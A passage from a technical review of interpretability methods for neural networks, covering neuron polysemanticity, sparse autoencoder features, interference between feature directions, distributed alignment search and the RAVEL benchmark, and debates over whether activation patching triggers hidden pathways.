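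Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron gains related functions as it develops. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history makes the neuron understandable, but ablating it to study "iy" may still affect "do it yourself". Related functions also violate the single-function assumption, although they are easier to anticipate than unrelated ones.

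Cammarata's case against superposition is strongest for image models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. When he retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of them. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the smaller ones represented broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than combinations of unrelated concepts, as the toy models would predict. He and Olah had published the best-known example of superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination. These results seriously challenge the standard account of image models, though they rely on Cammarata's own judgement of which neurons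 are interpretable. They may not carry over to language models, which have many more rare concepts to store.

Tigges and colleagues come closer to measuring a neuron's causal role. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into *modes*. This method can distinguish two uses of a neuron even when the texts that activate it look alike, or show that different texts involve the same computation. They accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

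A judge model given a short description of a neuron could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This does not rule out a second function, because a description of the main function would still score highly if the other were rare. In a harder test, a simulation of the neuron based on its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The simulation covered only strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues found account for most of a neuron's influence.

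They also measured *sparsity*, meaning how few neurons the model needs at once. Their model is a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within each family of standard models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had exactly one job, a complete account of one prediction could still involve hundreds of thousands of them.

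inneratom-ai also found that routing can make neurons look more specialised. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons were selective among the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method produced nearly the same selectivity, so much of the specialisation came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and has not yet tested Cammarata's 90%.

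### One output with several uses

Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1% measures something different from Cammarata's 90%, so it isn't a stronger version of the same result. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output at a given moment. A neuron could contribute one concept on one input and serve an unrelated purpose on another without ever counting as contributing two concepts at once.

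A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John", which the model uses to recall both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one function when judged by its output, but it looks polysemantic when judged by the inputs that activate it, and an automated description of those inputs does not mention "John". Researchers who ran a patching study using only prompts about hacking tools might label it a cybersecurity neuron, and removing it for that reason could damage the model's knowledge of the Bible.

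In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. Steering depends on a neuron's output and detection on when it activates, so the results fit the view that neurons are cleaner in their outputs than in their inputs. In causal studies, a label based on a neuron's output is therefore more likely to hold on new prompts than one based on a single task.

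### Whether SAE features repair the problem

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to avoid intervening on polysemantic components. They can train an SAE on a head's or layer's activations and then change a single learned feature, leaving the rest of the activation as it was. This helps only if each feature has one function.

Some learned features do well on careful tests. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues examined the feature that predicts "board" by induction, and wrote a simple rule to identify the contexts where it should activate. Strong activations nearly always matched the rule, but some weak ones did not. In a million tokens, the feature failed to activate in 68 contexts where the rule applied, and "board" was clearly the wrong prediction in those contexts. Few features have been tested this carefully. In GPT-2 small, they judged 30 random features for most layers,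 using each feature's strongest examples, and found about 80% interpretable on average.

A larger problem is that the features depend on the dictionary's size. Lin and Liu describe experiments by Leask and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. About a third of the larger dictionary's features were absent from the smaller one. A researcher could therefore intervene on every feature in the smaller dictionary and still miss some of the information in the activations.

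Leask and colleagues also trained SAEs on the features, and found that features from a large dictionary could break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. A hypothetical feature for French cities might combine one for France with one for cities. Growing a dictionary can also cause *feature splitting*, in which one general feature becomes several narrow ones. For example, a single animal feature in a small dictionary might become separate dog and cat features in a larger one. Ablating the animal feature would affect sentences about both dogs and cats, while ablating the dog feature would affect only some of them. Each feature could have one function at its own level of detail, so a claim that a feature has one function has to state that level. Similarly, in Cammarata's image models, one car neuron in a small network becomes several neurons for particular cars in a larger one.

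Lin and Liu conclude that these findings invalidate the assumption that features cannot be broken down further, and that the choice among dictionaries is arbitrary without a standard set of features. The first conclusion is well supported for the dictionaries that Leask and colleagues tested. The second is too strong, because about two-thirds of the larger dictionary's features were not new, and an arbitrary set of directions would be unlikely to overlap that much.

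Interpretability scores do not show whether the network uses a feature. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. To show that a feature has one causal function, researchers have to change it on varied inputs and measure what else changes.

SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained. Kissane and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2 small recovered 76% to 99% of the performance that the model loses when a layer's attention output is set to zero. Using neurons avoids this approximation error because they are part of the original network. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, neuron circuits were as small as SAE circuits and equally faithful, so the SAE's approximation brought no clear benefit on that task.

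### Training networks to have simpler parts

Developers could instead train a network so that its parts have fewer functions. Gao and colleagues tried this in 2025 with *weight-sparse transformers*, which keep most of their weights at zero throughout training. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which limits the signals that can activate it and the components that can use its output. For simple tasks, they removed everything the model did not need and found small circuits whose neurons often matched recognisable concepts.

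At a given size, making the weights sparser made the models worse at predicting text. Larger models had a better trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and current language models have billions. Their results come from networks trained in this way and do not show that ordinary networks contain equally simple parts. Sparse connections also cannot guarantee one function per neuron. A neuron with very few connections could still promote "John" both in text about the password cracker and in text about the Gospel.

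## Whether one concept can be changed without changing others

A feature with only one function can still be impossible to change alone, because its direction may overlap with the directions of other features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) and edits to single features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) both depend on the assumption of separate encoding, which is that each feature can be changed without changing the others.

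### The arithmetic of interference

A later component can read a feature by projecting the activation vector h onto that feature's direction. If every direction has length 1, and feature i has direction wᵢ and value fᵢ, the reading is

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the signal, and the sum is *interference* from the other features. Each overlap wᵢ · wⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two directions. For random directions in m dimensions, this cosine averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√m. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. If a researcher raises one feature by 1, the reading of any other feature moves by about 0.016, which is negligible.

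Small overlaps can still add up. Suppose 100 other features are active, each with a value of 1. Their overlaps with feature i have random signs and partly cancel, so the combined disturbance is about √100 × 1/64, or 0.16. If all the overlaps had the same sign, the disturbance would be 100 × 1/64, or 1.56, which is larger than the feature itself.

Most of this interference is present before anyone intervenes, and the network has learned to function despite it. Shi and colleagues note, for example, that a ReLU with a negative bias removes small false readings, although it also shrinks the true ones. Editing one feature adds only 0.016 of interference to each other reading. The interference grows if researchers push a feature to ten times its usual value, which moves every other reading by about 0.16, or if they change many features together, as DAS does when it swaps a large subspace.

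Rearranging a network's features can't remove these overlaps. A lower bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions must have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.0151, and random directions come close to that minimum, at 0.0156. Only overlaps far above this level threaten separate encoding.

### Why correlated concepts overlap more

Superposition works well for features that rarely occur together. Features that usually occur together can benefit from pointing the same way, because interference from one then pushes the reading of the other towards its correct value.

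In a simple example, a single neuron has to store two features, each either 0 or 1. Both are present on 9% of inputs, exactly one on 2%, and neither on the rest. If the features have opposite signs, so that h = f₁ − f₂, they cancel whenever both are present. Both readings are then wrong by 1, so the expected squared error is 2 × 0.09 = 0.18. If the neuron stores their average, h = ½(f₁ + f₂), and the network uses h as its estimate of both, the readings are wrong only when the features differ. Each is then off by ½, so the expected squared error is 0.02 × (¼ + ¼) = 0.01. Storing the average makes the error 18 times smaller, but raising one feature now also raises the other.

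With more room, a network could keep the two features partly distinct. If their directions had a cosine of 0.6, changing one by 1 would move the reading of the other by 0.6, nearly 40 times the effect of a random overlap. Shi and colleagues note, however, that features that often occur together may need to be kept apart, depending on the data and the training objective. They describe toy models in which correlated features form clusters and rings when the layer is narrow or the training method penalises large weights.

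Correlations in the training pairs can also lead distributed alignment search (DAS) to a subspace that holds more than the intended concept. If every pair that changes a city's country also changes its language, a subspace that holds both would score as well as one that holds only the country, even if the network encoded the two separately.

### Training a network to reduce overlap

Miller and colleagues derive a bound on how far an edit spills over. They compare the output probabilities after an ideal edit, which changes one feature by δ and leaves the rest alone, with those after the real edit. The squared difference, averaged over features, is at most

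½‖A‖² · E‖(G − I)Z‖² + ½‖A‖² · δ² (d − 1) μ

Z holds the values of the d features, G holds the overlaps between their directions, I is the identity matrix, and μ is the average squared overlap between different features. A maps features to the output, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The first term is the interference already present, and the second is the interference the edit adds, which quadruples when the size of the edit doubles.

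The bound on spill-over can be very loose. For 65,536 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, (d − 1)μ is about 28. The squared disturbances to all the other readings therefore add up to about 28 times the square of the edit, even though each disturbance is only about 2% of the edit. This would matter if later layers responded to every small disturbance, as the linear readout in the derivation does, but nonlinear components may ignore most of them. Reducing overlap lowers the bound but may not lower spill-over itself, which has to be measured in experiments.

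Miller and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B. They took an SAE with 65,536 features, of which 20 are active at a time, and trained it further with a penalty on the overlap between feature directions. They then fixed those directions, inserted the SAE halfway through the model so that all information had to pass through it, and retrained the model's attention weights around it on mathematics problems. They ran this procedure without the penalty and at three penalty strengths.

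Next they found 12 features that each stood for a man's first name. Whenever one of these features was active, they switched it off and switched on the feature for another name, which would ideally change only the name. They ran 3,960 tests, covering 12 original names, 11 replacements for each, and 30 word problems.

The model used the right new name 62.2% of the time with no penalty and 74.9% with the strictest penalty. Accuracy did not differ significantly between penalties on either the edited problems or GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. All versions almost always dropped the old name, so the penalty made it easier to insert a concept but not to remove one.

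The two direct measures of spill-over improved much less. The share of the model's original wording that survived the edit, in the same order, rose from 0.763 without a penalty to 0.773 with the strictest one, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The change in the mix of active SAE features, where 0 means no change, fell from 0.222 to 0.214. Both measures were worse with either of the two milder penalties than with no penalty.

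The experiment shows that retraining can make a network somewhat easier to edit, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks encode concepts separately. It was an easy test of isolation because the name in these problems never affects the answer, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. Editing a quantity in the problem would be a much stronger test. The model with the strictest penalty also used about a third fewer features than the model without a penalty, so some of the reduction in overlap may have come from storing fewer concepts.

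Stricter penalties mostly helped with other concepts and models too, though the results were mixed. When Miller and colleagues swapped animals instead of names, accuracy was 72.5% with the strictest penalty and 62.8% without, but the correct new animal appeared about equally often. In Llama 3.2 1B, stricter penalties led to more correct new names and fewer leftover old ones.

### Scoring effect and isolation separately

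A subspace with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can still encode other concepts that the task doesn't test. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced *RAVEL*, a benchmark that also tests those other concepts.

RAVEL contains entities such as cities, verbs and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes. Suppose a researcher has found a subspace meant to hold a city's continent. The researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the subspace's value with the one from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The researcher then makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The *Cause* score is how often the target attribute changes as intended, and the *Iso* score is how often the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is their average.

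Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2 7B (2023). Standard DAS learns only from cases where the target attribute should change. Huang and colleagues introduced multi-task DAS, which also learns from cases where other attributes should stay the same. The table gives the results for cities not used in training.

| Attribute | DAS: target changed | DAS: others spared | Multi-task DAS: target changed | Multi-task DAS: others spared |
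|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86% | 67% | 69% | 92% |
| Country | 84% | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| Language | 74% | 36% | 52% | 86% |
| Latitude | 63% | 53% | 48% | 91% |
| Longitude | 57% | 50% | 46% | 93% |
| Time zone | 74% | 71% | 62% | 93% |
| Average | 73% | 51% | 57% | 90% |

Swapping the subspace that standard DAS found changed the country 84% of the time, but left the other attributes unchanged only 30% of the time. Reporting only the first number would be very misleading. Multi-task DAS found much better isolated subspaces, so part of the problem was the training objective and not the network. However, its swaps changed the target less often for every attribute.

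An intervention that did nothing would score about 50% overall, because it would leave almost every other attribute unchanged but almost never change the target. Across all entity types, standard DAS scored 56.5% on unseen entities, multi-task DAS scored 60.1%, and SAE features scored 48.6%. For cities, the SAE features left other attributes unchanged 82% of the time but changed the target only 24% of the time, so much of their apparent isolation came from having little effect.

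The Iso score can also be high even when a method fails completely on one attribute. For each city attribute, five others should stay unchanged, so a swap that always changed one of them and never changed the other four would still score 80%. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude, while language and continent could be separated. All five supervised methods struggled with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model, or at least in the one token position they studied, rather than in a particular search method.

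The clearest failure to change one concept alone involves verbs. Huang and colleagues tried to change a verb's past tense without changing its third-person form, so that the model would treat "walk" as having another verb's past tense but still produce "walks". On unseen verbs, standard DAS changed the past tense 92% of the time but left the other attributes unchanged only 12% of the time. Multi-task DAS left them unchanged 88% of the time but changed the past tense only about 1% of the time. The model probably stores which verb it is and computes each form when needed, in which case there is no separate past tense to swap.

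Some of what RAVEL counts as failed isolation may be normal network behavior. If later layers compute the language from the country, changing the country *should* change the language, even if each has its own subspace. Modularity allows a change in one variable to affect the variables that depend on it. For the country subspace that multi-task DAS found, the Iso score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. This could be because the model had already computed some of the other attributes by layer 16, so changing the country no longer affected them, or because the encodings themselves became more separate.

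### Swapping a carry

Addition is a cleaner test because its rules specify exactly what a change should affect. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried to swap the carry in problems given to Olmo-3-7B, a model whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. In 1,234 + 2,143, for example, the units column gives 7 and nothing is carried. Swapping in the carry of 1 from a problem whose units column gives 17 should change the answer from 3,377 to 3,387. No other digit should change, because the tens column still produces no carry.

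Dalton used Boundless DAS, which learns how many dimensions to swap, and trained it on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems. The table shows results on 64 new pairs for the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and for the final model, which also had preference training and reinforcement learning.

| | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions swapped, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
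| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |
| Exactly the predicted answer | 1.6% | 12.5% |

Swapping about half of the activation rarely changed the target digit. In the earlier version of the model, it changed the target digit in one of 64 pairs but changed some other digit in 24. The subspace may therefore be this large only because the search never found a useful signal for narrowing its boundaries, so its size is no evidence that the carry is spread over 2,000 dimensions.

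Other interventions failed too. Linear classifiers could predict the carry from activations at the end of the prompt with 71–74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing activations along the direction the classifiers used had no more effect on the answer than pushing them along random directions. Dalton also replaced whole activations in layer 27 of 32 at the eight tokens before the relevant calculation, but this never produced the full predicted answer in 64 new pairs.

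Patching whole activations does not require concepts to be encoded separately, so the last result makes it harder to blame the failure on a lack of separate encoding. It suggests that the relevant information was elsewhere, at least by that layer. The model might, for instance, recompute the carry from the original digits. Dalton lists a distributed computation and a nonlinear encoding as possible explanations, but warns that the experiments cannot distinguish these from a poor choice of location, a failed search, or a model that does not use carries in the expected way.

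### Circles and helices

Some concepts need more than one dimension to represent them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. GPT-2 also arranges the years of the twentieth century this way. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggest that these models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

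If the days are evenly spaced, day number k has the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Day 0 is at (1, 0) and day 2 is at about (−0.22, 0.97). If a researcher replaces only the first coordinate of day 0 with that of day 2, the result is (−0.22, 0), which is near the centre of the circle and doesn't correspond to any day. Replacing both coordinates gives day 2.

Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might form a reducible feature, because a place's latitude could be independent of its longitude. The two coordinates of a weekday are not independent, because together they must give a point on the circle.

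Engels and colleagues stress that each circle of this kind lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, so linear DAS can swap the whole concept if it uses at least two dimensions. Some researchers have reported that numbers are represented as a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles for repeating patterns. The helix also lies in a linear subspace, so DAS can swap it too, but the swap needs more dimensions than for a circle.

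SAEs handle circles less well. Engels and colleagues explain that an SAE is likely to cover a circle with many features that point in similar directions, because it can then use fewer of them at a time. Editing one of those features changes only part of the weekday concept. An overlap penalty like the one Miller and colleagues used would push such features apart, even though they overlap because of the shape of one concept and not because several concepts interfere.

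Engels and colleagues also reported that adding an early or late time of day moved a weekday's representation towards the neighbouring day. If positions between Monday and Tuesday stood for times of day, changing the time would also partly change the day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with prompts that gave a clock time and a day. They found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. Within the plane, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

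In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday activation around the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted. Moving it outside the circle's plane, along the difference between "late" and "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model seems to encode these two related concepts, weekday and time of day, largely separately.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the circle of days behaves like seven separate states. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Replacing one day's activation with another's is therefore safer than setting the activation to a point between two days, because that point may not represent anything.

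### Encoding by magnitude

Linear DAS does fail on an encoding found in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. The smallest networks stored each token in the same direction at every position and encoded the position in the size of the vector. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion* representation because the tokens lie in layers of decreasing size.

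Similarly, the sequence 3, 7, 4 can be stored as the decimal 3 + 0.7 + 0.04 = 3.74. All three digits lie on one line, so the middle digit has no direction of its own, and any linear reading of 3.74 mixes them. The network avoids this problem by reading the layers in order. It outputs the token in the largest layer, receives that token back as its next input, and subtracts it from the state, which leaves the next token as the largest.

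Csordás and colleagues compared three interventions for changing one or more tokens in a stored sequence. The first was a version of DAS that looked for a separate linear subspace for each position. The second looked for subspaces that held pairs of neighbouring tokens. The onion intervention instead added a scaled difference,

h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (e(new) − e(old))

where e is a learned vector for each token, sⱼ is a learned scale for position j, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. In the decimal example, changing the 7 to a 2 means adding 0.1 × (2 − 7) = −0.5, which gives 3.24. The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended sequence.

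| Size of the network's state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear subspace per token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear subspace per pair of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion intervention | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the two smallest networks, linear DAS failed almost completely, even though they repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly. A weak search probably doesn't explain the failure, because DAS succeeded on networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs as input and so could not peel off the layers one by one. The networks probably use the onion code because it takes less space. Giving each of 30 tokens its own direction at each of nine positions would take 270 directions, while the onion code needs only 30.

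The small networks satisfy only part of the separate-encoding assumption. No token has its own linear part of the state, but a researcher who knows the encoding can usually change one token without changing the others. A more suitable map can therefore separate concepts that a linear search cannot.

It is unclear how often this matters in language models. The onion code suits sequences that a network reads back in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues did not test for it in transformers. They suspect that similar pressure may act on language models, because these also store many features in limited space. They found the code by inspecting the small networks' internal gates, which closed gradually over the sequence, and then designed an intervention to match it. Nobody has an equally specific, testable hypothesis about the carry in Olmo.

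## Whether patched activations trigger pathways the network does not normally use

Even if a direction encodes only one concept, swapping the value along it combines that concept's value from one input with the values of everything else from another. If these values cannot be freely recombined and the network does not process the mixture as it would a normal activation, the output may change for reasons unrelated to how the network usually performs the task.

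### How a swap leaves the normal range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, start with a geometric argument. Suppose the activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. A researcher takes two of them, c + u and c + v, and builds a new activation from the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other. Its distance from the centre is

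√(u₁² + v₂²)

If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both original points lie on the edge of the disc, but the new point is r√2 from the center, about 41% farther out than the edge.

Swapping coordinates between any two points of a set always gives another point of the set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. This is because swaps can build any such combination, starting with a point that has the first value, swapping in the second value from a point that has it, and continuing through the remaining coordinates. A convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points, meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

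The argument shows that some swaps land outside the set, but not that most do. If points are spread evenly over the disc, only about one random swap in ten lands outside it. Researchers therefore need to measure how far outside the set real interventions go.

Grant and colleagues did this with the *earth mover's distance*, which is the least average distance that the points in one cloud must move to match another cloud. They tested three methods:

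- mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two groups' average activations, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct
- reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), in the same model
- Boundless DAS, in the price-tagging experiment with Alpaca

In each case, the altered activations were further from a sample of natural activations than other natural activations were. The SAE test involved no edits to features, so its result reflects only reconstruction error. Grant and colleagues stress that these distances do not show that any of the methods reached a wrong conclusion.

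### When leaving the normal range matters

Some departures from normal activations do not affect the computation. If a later component reads the activation h through a matrix W, and a change v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. Such changes form the *null space* of W. A departure can also be harmless if later layers respond only to the sign of a value and patching changes only its size.

Other departures activate a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. They give an example with four inputs and three units:

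unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the three units and answers "A" if the total is above zero. Each class has two natural activations. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B activations.

| Activation | h | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
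|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the A activations | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

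The patch changes both answers from B to A, so a score based on answers would be perfect. But in the first case the new answer comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural input activates.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest point between the natural class A activations. Unit 3 then switches off and the answer is no longer A, which they take as confirmation that the departure caused the effect. The check is weaker than it looks because the nearest point is the average of the two class A activations, which the network doesn't classify as A (last row of the table). A point between natural activations can be as unlike those the network normally produces as a point outside them.

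A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, and a context value that favours it. With the patch, the network switches to C once the context value exceeds 0.75, while on natural activations it would not switch at any value below 1. A researcher who tested only low context values would conclude that the patch had no side effects.

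Triggering a pathway the network does not normally use undermines some claims but not others. If adding a vector makes the network answer A through such a pathway, the result supports the claim that the vector can produce A, but not that the network normally reaches A in this way.

### Training interventions to stay close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues try to reduce the problem by adding a penalty to DAS. For each swap, they average natural activations that already have the values the patched activation should have. If this average is t and the patched activation is h\*, the penalty is

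½‖h\* − t‖² − ½ cos(h\*, t)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With a small weight on this penalty, Boundless DAS kept its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the Alpaca task while the patched activations moved closer to natural ones.

They also tested a version of the penalty that applies only to the subspaces DAS swaps, using artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 of noise. Training on this penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, with an IIA of about 0.999 compared with 0.997 for ordinary DAS. It also transferred better to classes with different spacing. Over 30 training runs, larger distances correlated with lower accuracy on the new classes (R² = 0.73). But those runs used three training objectives, and differences between the objectives could explain much of the correlation.

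The penalty has the same weakness as the projection check, because its target is an average. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that hidden pathways may remain even when the distance is reduced, and that they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

### The interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way in which a search for subspaces can produce a hidden pathway by itself. Consider the neurons inside an MLP block, which affect the rest of the network only through an output matrix W. The illusion needs two directions at right angles, each of length 1:

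1. The direction d separates the inputs, so that the source and base activations differ along it by some amount Δ. But Wd = 0, so nothing later in the network can read it.
2. The direction s can steer the output, because Ws pushes the model towards the other answer. But s is *dormant*, meaning that it has nearly the same value on both inputs.
3. The search combines them into v = (d + s)/√2.
4. The source and base differ along v by Δ/√2, so swapping along v adds (Δ/√2)·v, which equals ½Δ·d + ½Δ·s.
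5. The matrix W removes the first part and passes on the second, so the block's output changes by ½Δ·Ws.

Swapping along d or s alone would have no effect, because W ignores d and the two inputs have the same value along s. Swapping along a combination of the two moves the activation along s because the inputs differ along d.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x by computing three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputting 2h₂ + h₃. The first value has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the input. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve h₃, produces the hidden values (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the output alone doesn't distinguish the two swaps.

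### Tests in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in a real model, GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In this task, the S-inhibition heads send the name-mover heads information about whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. The researchers used DAS to find a single direction for this information at the last token in each of two places: the MLP block in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream after layer 8, which feeds into the name-mover heads.

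They then removed the part of each direction that should not matter. For the MLP, this was the part in the null space of W, which spans at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions. For the residual stream, it was the part that does not affect the name-movers' queries. In the table, a fall of 100% means the logit difference between the right and wrong names drops to zero.

| What they patched | Average fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
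|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the irrelevant part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the irrelevant part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction has a sizeable effect, but most of it disappears when the component in W's nullspace is removed. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helps the model, which would be strange if the MLP carried the information. The residual-stream direction passes both checks, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-movers' attention is most sensitive.

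Makelov and colleagues tested all of these directions on names and sentence templates not used in training, so memorising the training sentences cannot explain the result. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. An MLP with random weights has not learned to pass on the position of a name, so the effect must come from somewhere else.

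Patching probably often triggers pathways the network does not normally use. When two components communicate through the residual stream, every MLP block between them also reads the stream, so its neurons tend to distinguish the same inputs. The block's output matrix can also usually write in the direction that the later component reads. The block therefore tends to have one direction that distinguishes the inputs and another that can affect the later component, whether or not it has any role in the task.

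In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues searched GPT-2 XL for activation directions that change a fact, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They found directions that worked in the MLP blocks, but the effect vanished when they removed the null-space part. This may explain an earlier finding about ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one block's output matrix. Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that such edits succeed even in layers that don't appear to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to changing activations along one direction. Without its null-space part, that change almost never produced the new fact. An edit can therefore succeed by creating a new pathway, so its success is not evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

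### Whether it is really an illusion

Several of DAS's developers disagree with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept most of the measurements but think they reflect ordinary features of how networks represent information.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that a valid direction can have a large part in the null space. Natural activations vary in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and there is no reason to expect those directions to avoid the null space of the later layers. In the copying network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the input. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch along only the remainder, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The direction loses 80% of its effect,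 so by this test it would be an illusion too.

The 80% figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe the test as patching along the line that the remainder spans, which means rescaling the remainder to length 1. The hidden values then become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the accepted direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because only one line in this small network affects the output and both remainders lie along it. Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this example, though not for the reason they give. In GPT-2's MLP block, 768 independent directions can affect the output, so a direction does not pass automatically.

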